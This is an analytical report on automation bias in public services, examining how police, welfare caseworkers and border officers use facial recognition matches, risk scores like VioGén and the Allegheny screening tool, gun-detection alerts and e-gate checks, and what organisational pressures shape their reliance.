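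Vagle's *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* presents the arrest as an example of deference to a machine, though it mistakenly attributes Fargo's admissions to West Fargo. That reading is plausible, because police knew that Lipps lived in Tennessee and a trained detective could have asked for her bank records. But ordinary confirmation bias could have produced the same case file once the detective had decided that she looked like the woman in the video. The chief blamed "a lack of knowledge", a third possible explanation and the one that training could most easily fix.

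The Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), which the city issued the day after the chief's press conference, addresses several of these errors. Detectives may not use other police forces' systems, and a supervisor must review the evidence before a file goes to a prosecutor. But the policy lists a "review of open social media accounts" among the ways to substantiate an identity. This helps if detectives use the accounts to check where someone was on the day of the crime, but comparing faces again only repeats the match.

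### Maryland, Jacksonville and England

Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, spent about six months in jail in 2021 over bank frauds in Maryland. A bank investigator had sent a still of the impostor to an email list of police and private investigators, and a recipient ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told one county's police that facial recognition software had suggested Williams. He told the next county's police only that the impostor "was recognized as Kimberlee Williams", and a detective there copied those words into her report. Another detective had warned, in an email also sent to her, that he was unsure how the bank had identified Williams and that police needed to verify the identification separately.

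This account comes from the ACLU, which represents Williams, but the letter quotes the memos and the report. The second detective seems to have trusted a bank employee and may not have known that software was involved, so this may not be simply a case of police trusting a machine. A rule that every identification must state its source might have helped her, but a warning about automation bias would not have.

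In May 2025, an undercover officer in Jacksonville, Florida, was posing as a 13-year-old girl on a dating app when a man sent photos of someone else that he had taken from the internet. A face search identified the man in the photos, a supermarket assistant manager whom The Florida Trib calls Nick, and sheriff's deputies arrested him. Nick hadn't sent the messages, but the match was correct, so a more accurate algorithm would have identified him just as readily. The outlet found no sign that investigators had asked for the account's data before the arrest, although the data would have led them to a man with a conviction for the same offence.

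In neighbouring Jacksonville Beach, police arrested a man named Dillon over an attempt to lure a child away from a McDonald's. He told them he had been more than 300 miles away, but they had a facial recognition match for him, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. The authorities later cleared him, and he is now suing.

Alvi Choudhury's case is similar. Thames Valley Police in England wanted a man for a burglary in Milton Keynes, and a face search matched him to Choudhury, who lived over 100 miles away in Southampton. Police there arrested Choudhury and held him for almost ten hours. His solicitor says the officers who came to interview him quickly agreed that he wasn't the man in the picture (Gould, in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*). That account is partisan, but it shows that police could have resolved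 the matter quickly by seeing him in person before arresting him.

Lipps, Williams, Dillon and Choudhury all lived far from the crimes. A detective who knows that a search covers millions of faces should be more doubtful of a match to someone who lives far away. Written rules did little to prevent these arrests, although under both FACESNXT's terms of use and English police guidance a match is only a lead.

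### How many arrests, and who counts them

Coverage of the cases gives no official count of wrongful arrests, so the best-known figures come from campaigners and researchers. In April 2026, Yu and Wessler named 14 people whom American police had wrongfully arrested after a false match. By September 2026, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, which works on police accountability, had put the number of known cases at 16 or more, according to Attack of the Fanboy.

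Both figures are minimums. Nick isn't on the April list, although police had arrested him almost a year earlier. Wessler has also claimed that some police deliberately avoid recording their use of AI, in which case a defendant might never find out that a search had pointed to them. The counts show that the same failures have recurred in many police departments since at least 2019, but they can't show how often a match goes wrong, because nobody knows how many searches police run or how many lead to a correct arrest.

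### The error rate that matters to the officer

In a live trial in Western Australia, cameras scanned about 905,000 faces and generated 209 alerts, of which 8 were wrong. That is about one error per 113,000 faces scanned (0.0009%), but one per 26 alerts (3.8%).

Both figures are accurate, but they measure different things. The first is roughly the chance that the system will wrongly flag any one passer-by. The second is the chance that a person it has flagged is the wrong one. Only the second should affect how an officer approaches a stop, because officers never deal with the 904,791 people who set off no alert. An officer who has heard only that the system is wrong once in 113,000 scans will be far too confident in an alert.

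The share of wrong alerts depends on how rare wanted people are, so the 3.8% could also change at the next location, even if the software did not. With a tenth as many wanted people and the same 8 errors, about 29% of alerts would have been wrong. An officer who has learned to trust alerts at a busy station with many wanted people may therefore trust them too much at a village fair.

An officer on the street can at least ask for identification before going further. Detectives who run retrospective searches rarely have a comparable error rate for them, because calculating one requires a record of how every lead turned out. Fargo's new policy calls for a monthly review of searches and case outcomes, which could eventually provide the data for one.

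### Whose faces the software gets wrong

An average error rate can also hide large differences between groups. The ACLU cites tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which false positives (wrong matches) were up to 100 times as common for images of Asian and Black people. These tests are several years old and the figure is an upper bound, so it doesn't show how any current system performs.

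Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the tool that police use to search custody photos in the Police National Database. The association of police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee local forces, said the test had revealed a "concerning in-built bias" and that in some circumstances the tool was more likely to wrongly match Black and Asian people. Gould, citing a Home Office overview from December 2025, gives a false positive rate of 5.3% for Asian men and 0% for white men, and of 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 41 to 76. Although the test found no false positives among white men, they could still occur.

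At those rates, a match for a young Asian man deserves much more doubt than a match for an older white man, but the two could look the same on a detective's screen. The officer who checks the match may also make the same mistake as the software. Choudhury told the *Guardian* that he assumed the officer had seen "a brown person with curly hair" and decided to arrest him. If he is right, the officer noticed only the features that Choudhury shared with the burglar, and those are the features that a wrongly matched person is most likely to share with the real suspect.

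According to Yu and Wessler, most of the people in the known American cases are Black, although Kimberlee Williams is white. There are too few cases to separate the software's errors from differences in whom police search for and whose photos they hold. Choudhury's photo was in the database only because police had wrongfully arrested him once before.

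## How do risk scores and automatic alerts steer police officers?

Risk scores and automatic alerts affect how much danger police expect, and when officers receive them matters a great deal. In Spain, officers assessing domestic violence victims see a risk score after hearing the victim, and they nearly always leave it unchanged. American officers responding to an automatic gun alert may learn of it minutes before they arrive, when they have almost nothing to check it against.

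### How a questionnaire decides a woman's protection

Spanish police have used VioGén since July 2007 to assess how likely a man is to attack his current or former partner again. By January 2025 they had made more than 7.1 million assessments, covering over 831,500 women. Spain's Interior Ministry set out the current rules in *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which took effect on June 30, 2025, together with a new version of the software, VioGén-2.

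The officer who takes the complaint, never the victim, fills in a form about the violence, the aggressor, the victim and any children, marking each risk indicator "yes", "no" or "don't know". Officers should check the victim's account against witnesses, relatives, documents and what they saw at the scene, and leave as few "don't knows" as possible. The software then uses a fixed formula, which does not learn from new cases, to assign one of four risk levels: low, medium, high or extreme. Officers must complete an assessment before the woman leaves the police station, but they can redo it for up to 72 hours if they have not yet sent the file to the court.

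Each level requires officers to apply a set of measures. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020), at the lowest levels officers discreetly checked on the woman from time to time, while at the highest they could give her an alarm button, track the aggressor's movements or guard her house. The level also sets the deadline for the next routine assessment, which is due within 72 hours for an extreme risk and, depending on whether a court order is in force, within 60 or 90 days for a low one.

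Officers may raise the risk level if they see signs of danger that the form does not cover, but they may not lower it. This is sensible, since an unnecessary patrol wastes a few hours and a missing one may lead to a death. But officers who raise the level give their own unit more work, while agreeing with the software takes no effort. *Victims denounce failures in VioGén, the algorithm against gender violence* (elDiario.es, 2022) reported that an external audit had found that some evaluations took available police resources into account. Under the 2025 rules, officers who lack the means to carry out a measure must tell their superiors and record the problem in the system.

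### What an acceptance rate of 95% means

AlgorithmWatch cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. Officials gave about the same figure to the New York Times, whose investigation ran in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). The auditing organisation Eticas also gives 95% in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk* and concludes that police are leaving the decision to an algorithm. These figures may all come from the same study, and they describe the system before its overhaul.

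The 95% acceptance rate alone doesn't show that officers rely on VioGén too much, since they would also accept 95% of scores if 95% were right. Because officers can't lower a level, the 95% must also include some scores that they thought were too high. Officers also supply the answers behind the score. One who is worried about a woman may mark "yes" where a colleague would mark "don't know", and this judgement can raise her risk level without being counted as an override.

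According to Eticas's findings in the AI Incident Database, officers raised the level even less often when they felt overworked, and human oversight of the scores was minimal and inconsistent. These findings are better evidence of a problem than the rate itself, although Eticas accepts that its sample was not representative. If the pattern is real, people who report when officers are busy most need a second opinion on their score.

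### The women whom VioGén rated low

Until 2025, VioGén's lowest risk level was "no appreciable risk". According to Interior Ministry figures reported by The Star, about 8% of the women at that level and 14% of those at low risk reported being harmed again. At least 247 women had been killed by a current or former partner since 2007 after a VioGén assessment. A judicial review covered 98 of those killings, and in 55 of them the software had put the woman at one of the two lowest levels.

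How useful the score is depends on how many women were in the bottom two levels altogether, not only on the 55 in those levels who died. Suppose, with invented numbers, that police assess 100,000 women and the software puts 85,000 of them in the bottom two levels. If 100 women die and 56 of them come from those levels, the death rate there is about 1 in 1,500, against 1 in 340 among the other women. The score would then have separated higher from lower risk quite well but still have underrated most of the women who died. The real figures are harder to interpret because some women with high scores may have survived thanks to the measures that the score triggered. Nobody can tell from these numbers how many of the 55 a higher level would have saved.

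The 8% figure is more useful to an officer because it means that one woman in twelve rated "no appreciable risk" reported further harm, and many others may not have reported it. The ministry abolished the level in 2025 and acknowledged that its name did not fit cases in which serious attacks followed. The new "low" level stands for the risk faced by the average female victim, and an officer is less likely to take that warning as a sign that a woman is safe.

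A score that is too low can also do harm later in the case. Police send the result to the judge and prosecutor, and judges can use it when they consider a restraining order. Under the new rules, officers may stop monitoring a low-risk case if no court order is in force and they see no conditions for another attack. An underestimate could therefore make an order less likely, which could in turn make it easier for police to stop monitoring. As a partial safeguard, VioGén-2 separately marks cases it classes as potentially lethal and recommends that the court have them evaluated further.

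The woman is probably best placed to check her score, but only 35% of the women in Eticas's audit knew theirs. Police must now tell each victim her risk level and the main indicators behind it, and record that they have done so. She can then point out what the form missed, for instance that the man still has a key to her flat.

### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On the evening of October 20, 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had been eating a bag of Doritos. At 7:04 p.m., Omnilert, the software the school system uses to search images from thousands of school cameras for guns, issued an alert about him.

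According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained staff review every alert, and only they are supposed to notify the police. By 7:06, two school safety managers and a county police official had reviewed this one and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal, who had also received the alert, reported it to the school's assigned police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23 in response to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

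Officers pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him. In WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*, they look at the alert image only after the search, and several decide that it looks more like a bag than a weapon. They may have judged the image differently before the search, when they did not yet know that he was unarmed. The face-matching experiment with "same person" labels showed how easily such information changes what people see.

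Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated how the cancellation was missed, and The Baltimore Banner reported the findings. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, paused the video and enlarged the image. Investigators thought that anyone zooming in on a phone could overlook the cancellation text. The principal tried to contact safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the grounds.

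The human review had reached the right conclusion 17 minutes before the first patrol car arrived, and a police official had taken part in it. The mistake was to send out unreviewed alerts widely and rely on a second message to withdraw them. Fewer than 1% of Omnilert's alerts had required a call to the police. The inspector general recommended that the school system reconsider how many people receive alerts, replace the text messages with Omnilert's app and train staff twice a year. School officials said they had trained principals before the launch, but they had no attendance records to prove it.

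The inspector general found no racial bias in the software, reasoning that it analyses moving objects and ignores race. But software that ignores race can still make more mistakes with some groups than with others, and only error rates for each group would show whether it does. Allen is Black, and his grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white pupils. That question is about possible selective adherence by the principal, so examining the software can't answer it.

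Besides following procedure, police may respond to a doubtful alert because few supervisors would want to explain why they had ignored one that turned out to be right. In November 2025 Omnilert reported a possible gun at another school in the county, Parkville High. According to Patch's *Students Relocated After AI Reports Possible Gun At Parkville High* (2025), a police supervisor asked for a search "out of an abundance of caution", and officers found no threat.

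### When a history of alerts becomes a reason to search someone

Alerts can also change how officers treat people unconnected to any alert. The clearest official finding comes from the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *CPD's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021). ShotSpotter uses microphones to detect and locate possible gunshots, and dispatchers then send officers there.

Inspectors examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police found evidence of a gun crime after 9.1% of them, and The Hill reports 1,056 investigatory stops linked to the alerts, or about 2% of the total. The 9.1% is not an accuracy rate, since a gunman can leave before the police arrive. In *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood*, the vendor, SoundThinking, replies that the audit covered police use of the tool rather than the tool itself, and that it relied on incomplete data. Both points are fair,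 but they don't affect what the inspectors found in officers' written reasons for stopping people.

In some of those reports, officers justified a stop or a pat-down partly by how often they believed ShotSpotter alerts occurred in the area, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General. American law lets officers consider the character of a place, but they still need grounds to suspect the particular person. A count of alerts, most of which led to no evidence of a gun crime, is weak evidence about someone walking there. The count also depends on where the city put the microphones, because an area without them has no alerts. The inspectors did not establish how many officers reasoned this way.

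Here the remedy is for supervisors to refuse "frequent alerts" as a reason for a stop. The Kenwood case needs a different remedy. Someone has to check the alert before dispatch, and the message should state its source, for example "camera software reports a possible gun, no witness". The officers who drove there had six minutes, and neither the cancellation nor the image seems to have reached them. They hardly showed automation bias as Jovchevski and colleagues define it, because they had no contrary evidence within reach. Telling them to be more sceptical of AI would have helped little when the call described a person with a weapon. A Spanish officer with a VioGén score can check much more easily, with a victim to question and up to three days to correct the form, so training in when to raise a level can help more there.

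### The rules in Berlin and Amsterdam

Predictive policing software forecasts where crimes are likely, to help commanders decide where to send patrols. Université Laval's *L’algorithmisation au sein des organisations publiques* summarises a 2021 study in which Meijer, Lorenz and Wessels compared how police in Berlin and Amsterdam used it. In Berlin they found an "algorithmic cage", with more control from above, and in Amsterdam an "algorithmic colleague", which left officers room for professional judgement.

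*The algocracy* examines KrimPro, the Berlin police's forecasting system. KrimPro has a central place in the organisation, and its predictions standardise the work of the staff who plan operations. Rewards and pressure from superiors encourage them to use its advice. An officer who follows a forecast under those conditions may not particularly trust it, and may simply think that following it is safer for their career, much like the Canadian lawyers who used risk tools to protect themselves.

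The two cities differ in more than their rules, and the comparison doesn't show which sent patrols to better places. Amsterdam's approach also has a drawback, because officers with wide discretion can ignore a correct forecast that surprises them. The Dutch officers in the escape-route experiment trusted advice more when it matched their experience. VioGén's rule is a compromise that a force could copy for other tools, letting officers depart from the score only in the direction where a mistake does less harm.

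## How do welfare caseworkers come to follow flags and profiles?

Welfare caseworkers usually have a file to check a flag against and more time than a patrol officer, so they should be well placed to catch a tool's mistakes. Whether they do depends heavily on the office they work in. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, reviewers received risk scores without reasons and worked under rules that punished parents' small mistakes almost as harshly as fraud. Polish job-centre staff were reluctant to overrule software they criticised. But in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child protection staff kept sending high-risk cases for investigation when a software error hid most of the tool's warnings.

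### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Parents in the Netherlands receive childcare benefit as an advance. They estimate their income and childcare hours and settle the difference later, so even honest claimants often get something wrong. From 2013, the tax authority's benefits office used a risk classification model to choose which applications its staff should examine by hand. The model was trained on earlier correct and incorrect applications, and it scored each new one for the risk that it contained an error. One of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

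Staff then reviewed the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International, which investigated the model in 2021, reported that these reviewers received no information about why a score was high. A reviewer who knows that the declared hours look too high can compare them with the childminder's invoices, but one who knows only the score has to search the whole file for a mistake. A family that has filled in forms for several years has probably made one, and finding it makes the flag look right even if something else caused the high score.

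The office's rules and habits, more than the software, turned a possible mistake into a presumption of fraud. The office often stopped payments while it investigated, so parents had to prove their entitlement while going without the money, and many never learned which document was missing. If it found a shortfall, such as a small unpaid part of the parents' own contribution, it could reclaim the whole year's benefit. The highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until 2019. Tens of thousands of families suffered, and many were left with debts of tens of thousands of euros.

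Officials can wrongly suspect families of fraud if they misunderstand what a flag means. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 of every 100 flagged applications contain a mistake and five involve deliberate fraud. Most flags would correctly identify a mistake, but an official who reads "high risk" as "fraud" would be wrong about 95 of the 100 families.

The scandal is ambiguous evidence of automation bias, though. Fraud investigators also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected a childminding agency, without needing a risk score. Reviewers who enforced an all-or-nothing rule may have trusted the model or simply followed instructions. Telling which would require knowing how often reviewers cleared flagged families and what evidence they had when they did not.

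### Why Polish job-centre staff kept the computer's profile

In Poland, researchers asked staff why they left automated results alone. Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed* describes how job centres had used an algorithm since 2014 to sort unemployed people into categories and allocate different types of help to them. According to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, the system was compulsory in every job centre until 2019. Previously, staff had judged who was vulnerable using legal categories such as long-term unemployment or single parenthood. Critics had complained that the old system was opaque and that staff favoured better-qualified jobseekers.

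Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, used interviews, documents and statistics, and found that staff were critical of the algorithm but still reluctant to override it. They attribute this to an ambiguous policy that came with electronic surveillance of staff, to the way local managers interpreted that policy, and to working conditions. They also point to differences between clerks, such as how far each took responsibility for the decision.

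Some clerks worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. They could do this because using the software required them to make many judgements about a person. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, an earlier paper by the same two researchers, points out that no legal rule governed those judgements and that they depended heavily on how the conversation with the jobseeker went. A clerk who thinks a man needs training might therefore record a doubtful answer in the way most likely to get him that training. The official statistics would count this as agreement with the computer. A low override rate can therefore reflect quiet resistance as well as blind acceptance, as with VioGén.

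*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) turns the Polish findings into a framework for studying frontline oversight, meaning the checks that staff carry out on automated decisions. Sztandar-Sztanderska argues that earlier research focused on the mental limitations that make people over-rely on machines and neglected the circumstances in which they work. Her framework covers four types of factor: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

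In an invented case, a clerk believes that the software has put a jobseeker in the wrong category. The obstacle to changing it is policy if the regulations do not explain what counts as a good reason for a change. It is organisational if the director asks for a list of everyone who changed a category last month. It is professional if the clerk has no training in assessing jobseekers and so doubts her own view, and technological if the screen does not show which answers produced the category. In each situation the clerk would leave the category as it was, and a supervisor who saw only the result might conclude that she trusted the software too much.

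### When Allegheny's scores were wrong

Allegheny County's child protection hotline provides evidence that staff can resist a faulty tool. Hotline staff take calls from teachers, relatives and others who suspect abuse or neglect, and decide whether to "screen in" each case, which means sending it for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. It uses county records, including those on past child welfare contact, criminal justice and behavioural health, to score the risk, from 1 to 20, that someone will report the child again or that the child will have to leave home. If the score for leaving home reaches 18, the tool shows a flag, and staff need a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

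For some time, database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool calculated scores from incomplete histories. After the county found and disclosed the fault, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova used it as a natural experiment in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, since causing such errors on purpose would have been unethical. They excluded referrals that had to be investigated and compared the displayed score with the correct one for the remaining 10,946, from August 2016 to December 2017. About 22% of the displayed scores were exactly right, 53% were too low and 24% too high, although most errors were small. Part of the mismatch was unrelated to the fault, because the recorded roles of the adults in a case sometimes changed after the call.

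The error hid far more flags than it created, as the counts show.

| | Flag on screen | No flag on screen |
|---|---|---|
| The case should have had a flag | 891 | 1,958 |
| The case should not have had a flag | 41 | 8,056 |

Before the tool arrived, staff investigated 65% of the cases that would have qualified for a flag. Afterwards they investigated 77%, so the tool did change their decisions. But the change didn't depend on staff seeing the flag. It failed to appear in 69% of the cases that should have had one, and staff investigated those families about as often as the 891 whose flag did appear.

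Fogliato and colleagues also ran a regression that allowed for the type of allegation, the month and the individual call worker. Among cases with the same correct score, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the screen showed too low a score as when it showed the right one. The families with scores that were too low needed more help. When staff investigated them, the odds that the county offered services or reopened an old case were about 2.8 times as high as for comparable families with accurate scores. Staff had evidently noticed something in the calls or records that even the corrected score missed. Their decisions also showed smaller racial gaps than the scores alone would have produced.

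The study has two important limits. The error was not random, so families with wrong scores differed from the others in ways that the researchers could only partly measure. Most of the errors were also small. Only about 10% of the wrong scores were off by more than five points, and most families who lost their flag still had a fairly high score, so a worker who simply followed the number would often have reached the same decision. The results are good evidence that staff did not follow the tool blindly, but weaker evidence that they would catch a large error, such as a score of 3 that should have been 19.

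Staff seem to have done less well with the 41 flags that should not have appeared. They investigated these families more often than similar families without a flag, and the investigations were less likely to lead to services. With so few cases, this is only a hint of automation bias, as the researchers acknowledge. A plausible reason is that the procedure made a false flag harder to correct than a missing one. A call worker could send an unflagged family for investigation without special permission, but a supervisor had to agree before a flagged case could be closed.

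### What the hotline workers could see

Fogliato and colleagues suggest several reasons for the corrections. Staff could still hear the caller and open the full records, which contained the correct history even when the tool was reading zeros. Many had learned to judge cases from those records before the tool existed. The screen also showed only a number, with no explanation. An explanation might have exposed the zeros, but staff might also have trusted it and not opened the records.

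For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues visited the hotline office about five years after the launch to see how staff worked. They spent about 37 hours in total observing or interviewing nine call workers and four supervisors, and asked them to think aloud as they made decisions. Staff said they relied mainly on the details of the allegation and its social setting, most of which the tool could not take into account.

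In one case, the score seemed high because the records included the child's father, but the call worker knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, staff sent the case for investigation despite its low score, because the caller had described a worrying relative who was visiting. Call workers also recognised what they called "retaliation reports", in which separated parents repeatedly report each other, and each new report can raise the score even if the child is in no danger. One call worker set aside a parent's criminal record because it was more than ten years old and the parent had since built a new life.

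These accounts explain how staff could override the model, but not how often they were right to. A call worker who dismisses a string of reports as a custody feud will sometimes be wrong, and the past reports that annoyed staff are in the model because they help predict later ones.

Staff knew much less about the tool than about the families. Most remembered only basic training in how to run it. The county had deliberately told them little about the model's inputs because it feared they would manipulate the data to get the score they wanted. Staff tried to work out how the tool behaved by guessing the score before it appeared, or by running the tool with and without a particular relative to see what changed. Many of their guesses were good, but some staff believed that more people in a family always meant a higher score, when the model gave extra children a negative weight. One supervisor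 saw a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the data, and such experiences made some staff distrust the tool altogether.

This kind of secrecy weakens human review. A worker who knows that the model counts a father's record can discount it when he is absent, but one who doesn't know may discount the wrong thing or assume that the score reflects a danger that only the computer has found.

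### Why staff agree against their own judgement

Even well-informed staff did not always act on what they knew. In the Allegheny interviews, several described pressure not to disagree with the tool too often. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the high-risk flag. Nobody knew whether there was an acceptable rate, but some believed they had exceeded it in certain months. One supervisor said "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Some staff admitted that they sometimes accepted a flag even though they thought the child was safe.

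When supervisors have a target for agreeing with the tool, or merely suspect that they do, they must consider whether a case is worth one of the month's overrides as well as whether the child needs a visit. Managers have a legitimate reason to monitor override rates, because a team that ignores every flag may be missing children in danger. Monitoring becomes a problem when staff think that managers count overrides without checking whether they were right.

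The effort of justifying an override also encourages staff to follow flags. Staff who rejected a high-risk flag had to write an explanation, which the designers had intended to prompt reflection and provide feedback. Staff found this tedious and said that managers rarely replied, and when they did, it was to explain why the score was correct. Some stopped offering feedback. Because accepting a flag required no explanation, the requirement discouraged staff from overriding the tool even when they had good reasons, and did not prompt them to reflect before accepting a bad flag.

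Time per case matters in much the same way. Suppose a benefits caseworker has 30 files to get through in seven and a half hours, and six of them carry a flag. If it takes 40 minutes to check a flag properly, those six take four hours and leave less than nine minutes for each of the other 24 files. A caseworker who accepts the flags may be trying to be fair to those 24 people. Fogliato and colleagues think having time to inspect the records may have helped Allegheny's staff avoid following the wrong scores.

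Fear of blame may also lead caseworkers to follow flags, though it is harder to measure. If a call worker closes a flagged case and the child is later hurt, the file shows the high score and who overrode it. If the worker orders a needless investigation, the burden falls on the family and the investigators. Investigators in Allegheny did complain, and supervisors struggled to explain their decisions because investigators never saw the score. One call worker estimated that always following the tool would require at least 50% more investigators. Complaints and limited staff therefore countered the pressure to agree with the tool, and one supervisor closed a case with a score of 13 partly to spare the investigators. Caseworkers who stop a benefit may face less resistance, since the main person to object is the claimant.

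Staff also told Kawakami and colleagues that they were less likely to disagree with the tool than before. The study of wrong scores covers only the first 17 months, when many workers had years of experience of working without scores. Of the 13 people in the later study, five had never done their current job without the tool. The early corrections may therefore have depended on skills that the county would have to maintain deliberately.

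### Avola and other current tools

Some newer tools give caseworkers much more information they can check. Several Dutch municipalities use Avola for social assistance claims. It is a rule engine, software that applies written legal rules to the data in a claim without learning patterns from past cases. Rotterdam's caseworkers have used it since June 2022, according to the national Algorithm Register's *Rights of Rotterdam residents* entry. Its report advises whether the applicant is entitled to benefits and shows how Avola applied the law and which data were decisive. The caseworker makes the decision and may depart from the advice.

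Such a report would have helped a Dutch reviewer of childcare claims, but it also has a weakness. If a woman's former partner moved out in March but the population register still lists him at her address, Avola would correctly apply the rules for couples, count his wages and advise a refusal. A caseworker who reads the legal reasoning will find no error, because the mistake is in the registered address. To catch it, the caseworker has to doubt a register entry that looks official.

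Rotterdam's entry covers only part of this risk. It lists incorrect information as the only possible cause of wrong advice, and states that wrong advice could lead an employee to refuse benefits to someone in a vulnerable position. The Leiden region began using Avola in August 2025, and its Algorithm Register entry, *Assess assistance application*, repeats most of Rotterdam's wording. The risk management section is a single sentence stating that an employee always checks the advice. It does not mention how long the employee has, what the check involves or how often employees disagree with the advice.

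*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) is a study of Avola in an unnamed Dutch city. The researchers asked eight people from the municipality, the ombudsman's office and civil society groups to help map how the city used and supervised it. A participant from a civil society group noted that the public register emphasised the caseworker's final say but could not show the conditions in which caseworkers decided. The researchers then worked out how a wrongful refusal might happen. Caseworkers could be short of time, and might have to justify any disagreement with Avola in writing to quality-control staff. They might also believe the software could not be wrong because it merely "implements the law".

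This is a scenario, not an observation of caseworkers, so it does not show that anyone has over-relied on Avola. But the city could not easily have found out whether anyone had. Its assessment of the tool's effect on fundamental rights gave no error rate, dismissing the matter as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". If staff handle each complaint separately and nobody adds them up, the same outdated record could cause many refusals before anyone sees a pattern.

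Research in other countries suggests that automation can leave caseworkers with less of the time and knowledge they need for checking. AUTO-WELF's *Getting people involved in welfare automation*, a policy brief from a research project in eight European countries, reports that new automated systems often bring caseworkers extra tasks and stress, and that many feel they are losing expertise. The brief does not give figures or separate the effects by country or type of tool, so it can't show how much these changes affect reliance. The systems it covers range from simple decision trees to large language models, and these probably affect caseworkers' skills in quite different ways.

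Losing personal contact with claimants may matter as much as losing skill. *The Digital Welfare State*, Kersing's 2026 doctoral thesis on Rotterdam, describes how a claimant's first contact with the city has changed from a face-to-face meeting to an online form that an official reads later. Allegheny's call workers knew about the jailed father and the visiting relative because they had spoken to people connected to the family. A caseworker who has only the form sees much the same information as the software, and so has little basis for questioning its advice.

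## How do border and immigration officers use automated recommendations?

Immigration staff often make decisions about people they have never met, and a wrong decision can end in detention or removal. Staff receive automated recommendations at passport gates, in visa offices, when choosing which case to pursue next and, in the United States, when stopping people in the street. Public documents contain far more about how these tools work than about what officers do with the results. They do show that officials using the UK's main case-prioritising tool must explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one.

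### At the passport gate

An e-gate compares a traveller's face with the photo stored in the passport and opens if the two are similar enough. If they aren't, an officer takes over. Most of the travellers the officer sees have been rejected by mistake. Suppose that 10,000 travellers use the gates and ten of them carry someone else's passport. If the gates turn away 3% of genuine travellers and nine of the ten impostors, the officer will see about 300 genuine travellers and nine impostors. An officer who waves everyone through after a glance will be right 97% of the time, and will probably come to expect the next rejection to be a false alarm too. Officers can therefore give the gate's rejections too little weight. Nobody checks the travellers it accepts, so the tenth impostor gets through.

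Careful officers can also make mistakes, because people are bad at comparing unfamiliar faces. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White and colleagues (2015) studied a system that screens passport applications for identity fraud. The software searches a large database of passport photos and returns a list of candidates, and a member of staff decides whether the applicant appears in it under another name. In the first experiment, participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces and more than 60% of the children's. In the second, passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students, while specially trained facial examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate than both groups.

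These results measure how well officers match faces, not how much they defer to the software. Even an officer who distrusts the software can pick the wrong face from its list. Daily practice had not helped the passport officers, perhaps because they rarely hear about the fraudulent applications they miss. The error rates don't carry over directly to an e-gate, where the officer compares one photo with a person who is present and can answer questions.

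A gate's refusal works like the "different person" label in the earlier face-matching experiment, so it should make officers more suspicious, but a long run of false alarms should make them less suspicious. Neither study tested border officers at working gates to see which effect is stronger.

### Europe's new border records

In October 2025 the European Union began to replace passport stamps with the Entry/Exit System (EES), a database that records when non-EU visitors arrive and leave. According to The Independent's *What is changing for British travellers to Europe in 2026?* (2026), visitors give four fingerprints and a facial image the first time, and usually need only a face scan after that. The system catches identity fraud and wanted criminals, and helps enforce the limit of 90 days' stay in any 180.

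In the system's first months, a border record could mislead an officer because member states had to register only some of their visitors. A woman might have been registered when she landed in Madrid in January, then flown home from an airport that had not yet switched the system on. The database could then hold an entry with no exit, which looks like an overstay. Officers were still stamping passports, so the stamp in hers would show that she had left. If a visitor's exit is missing from the database now, there is no stamp, and the visitor would need something like a boarding pass to prove it. Such gaps may be rare, but officers now have less independent evidence to check the database against.

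Border officers also have little time. The EU's Entry/Exit System (EES) became fully operational on April 10, 2026, and Drayton, in *Holidaymakers warned of delays as new EU border checks come into force*, quotes the airports' trade body as saying that processing takes 70% longer where countries use it. By June an airline association was warning of waits of up to six hours, and in December Cudahy (2026), in *EES waits at Europe airports 'unacceptable,' travel sector says*, reported that the industry was still complaining. Airports and airlines want governments to relax the checks, so they have an interest in stressing the delays. But even a two-hour queue gives an officer a good reason to accept what the screen shows.

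According to Club of Mozambique's *Europe's new border control, EES, Is now operational* (2026), the system had recorded 45 million crossings by April, and border authorities had refused entry to 24,000 people. That is about one refusal for every 1,900 crossings, counting both arrivals and departures. These figures give little indication of how much officers rely on automatic alerts, because they don't separate refusals that followed an alert from those for other reasons, such as a missing visa. They also don't show how often an officer looked into an alert and decided that it was wrong.

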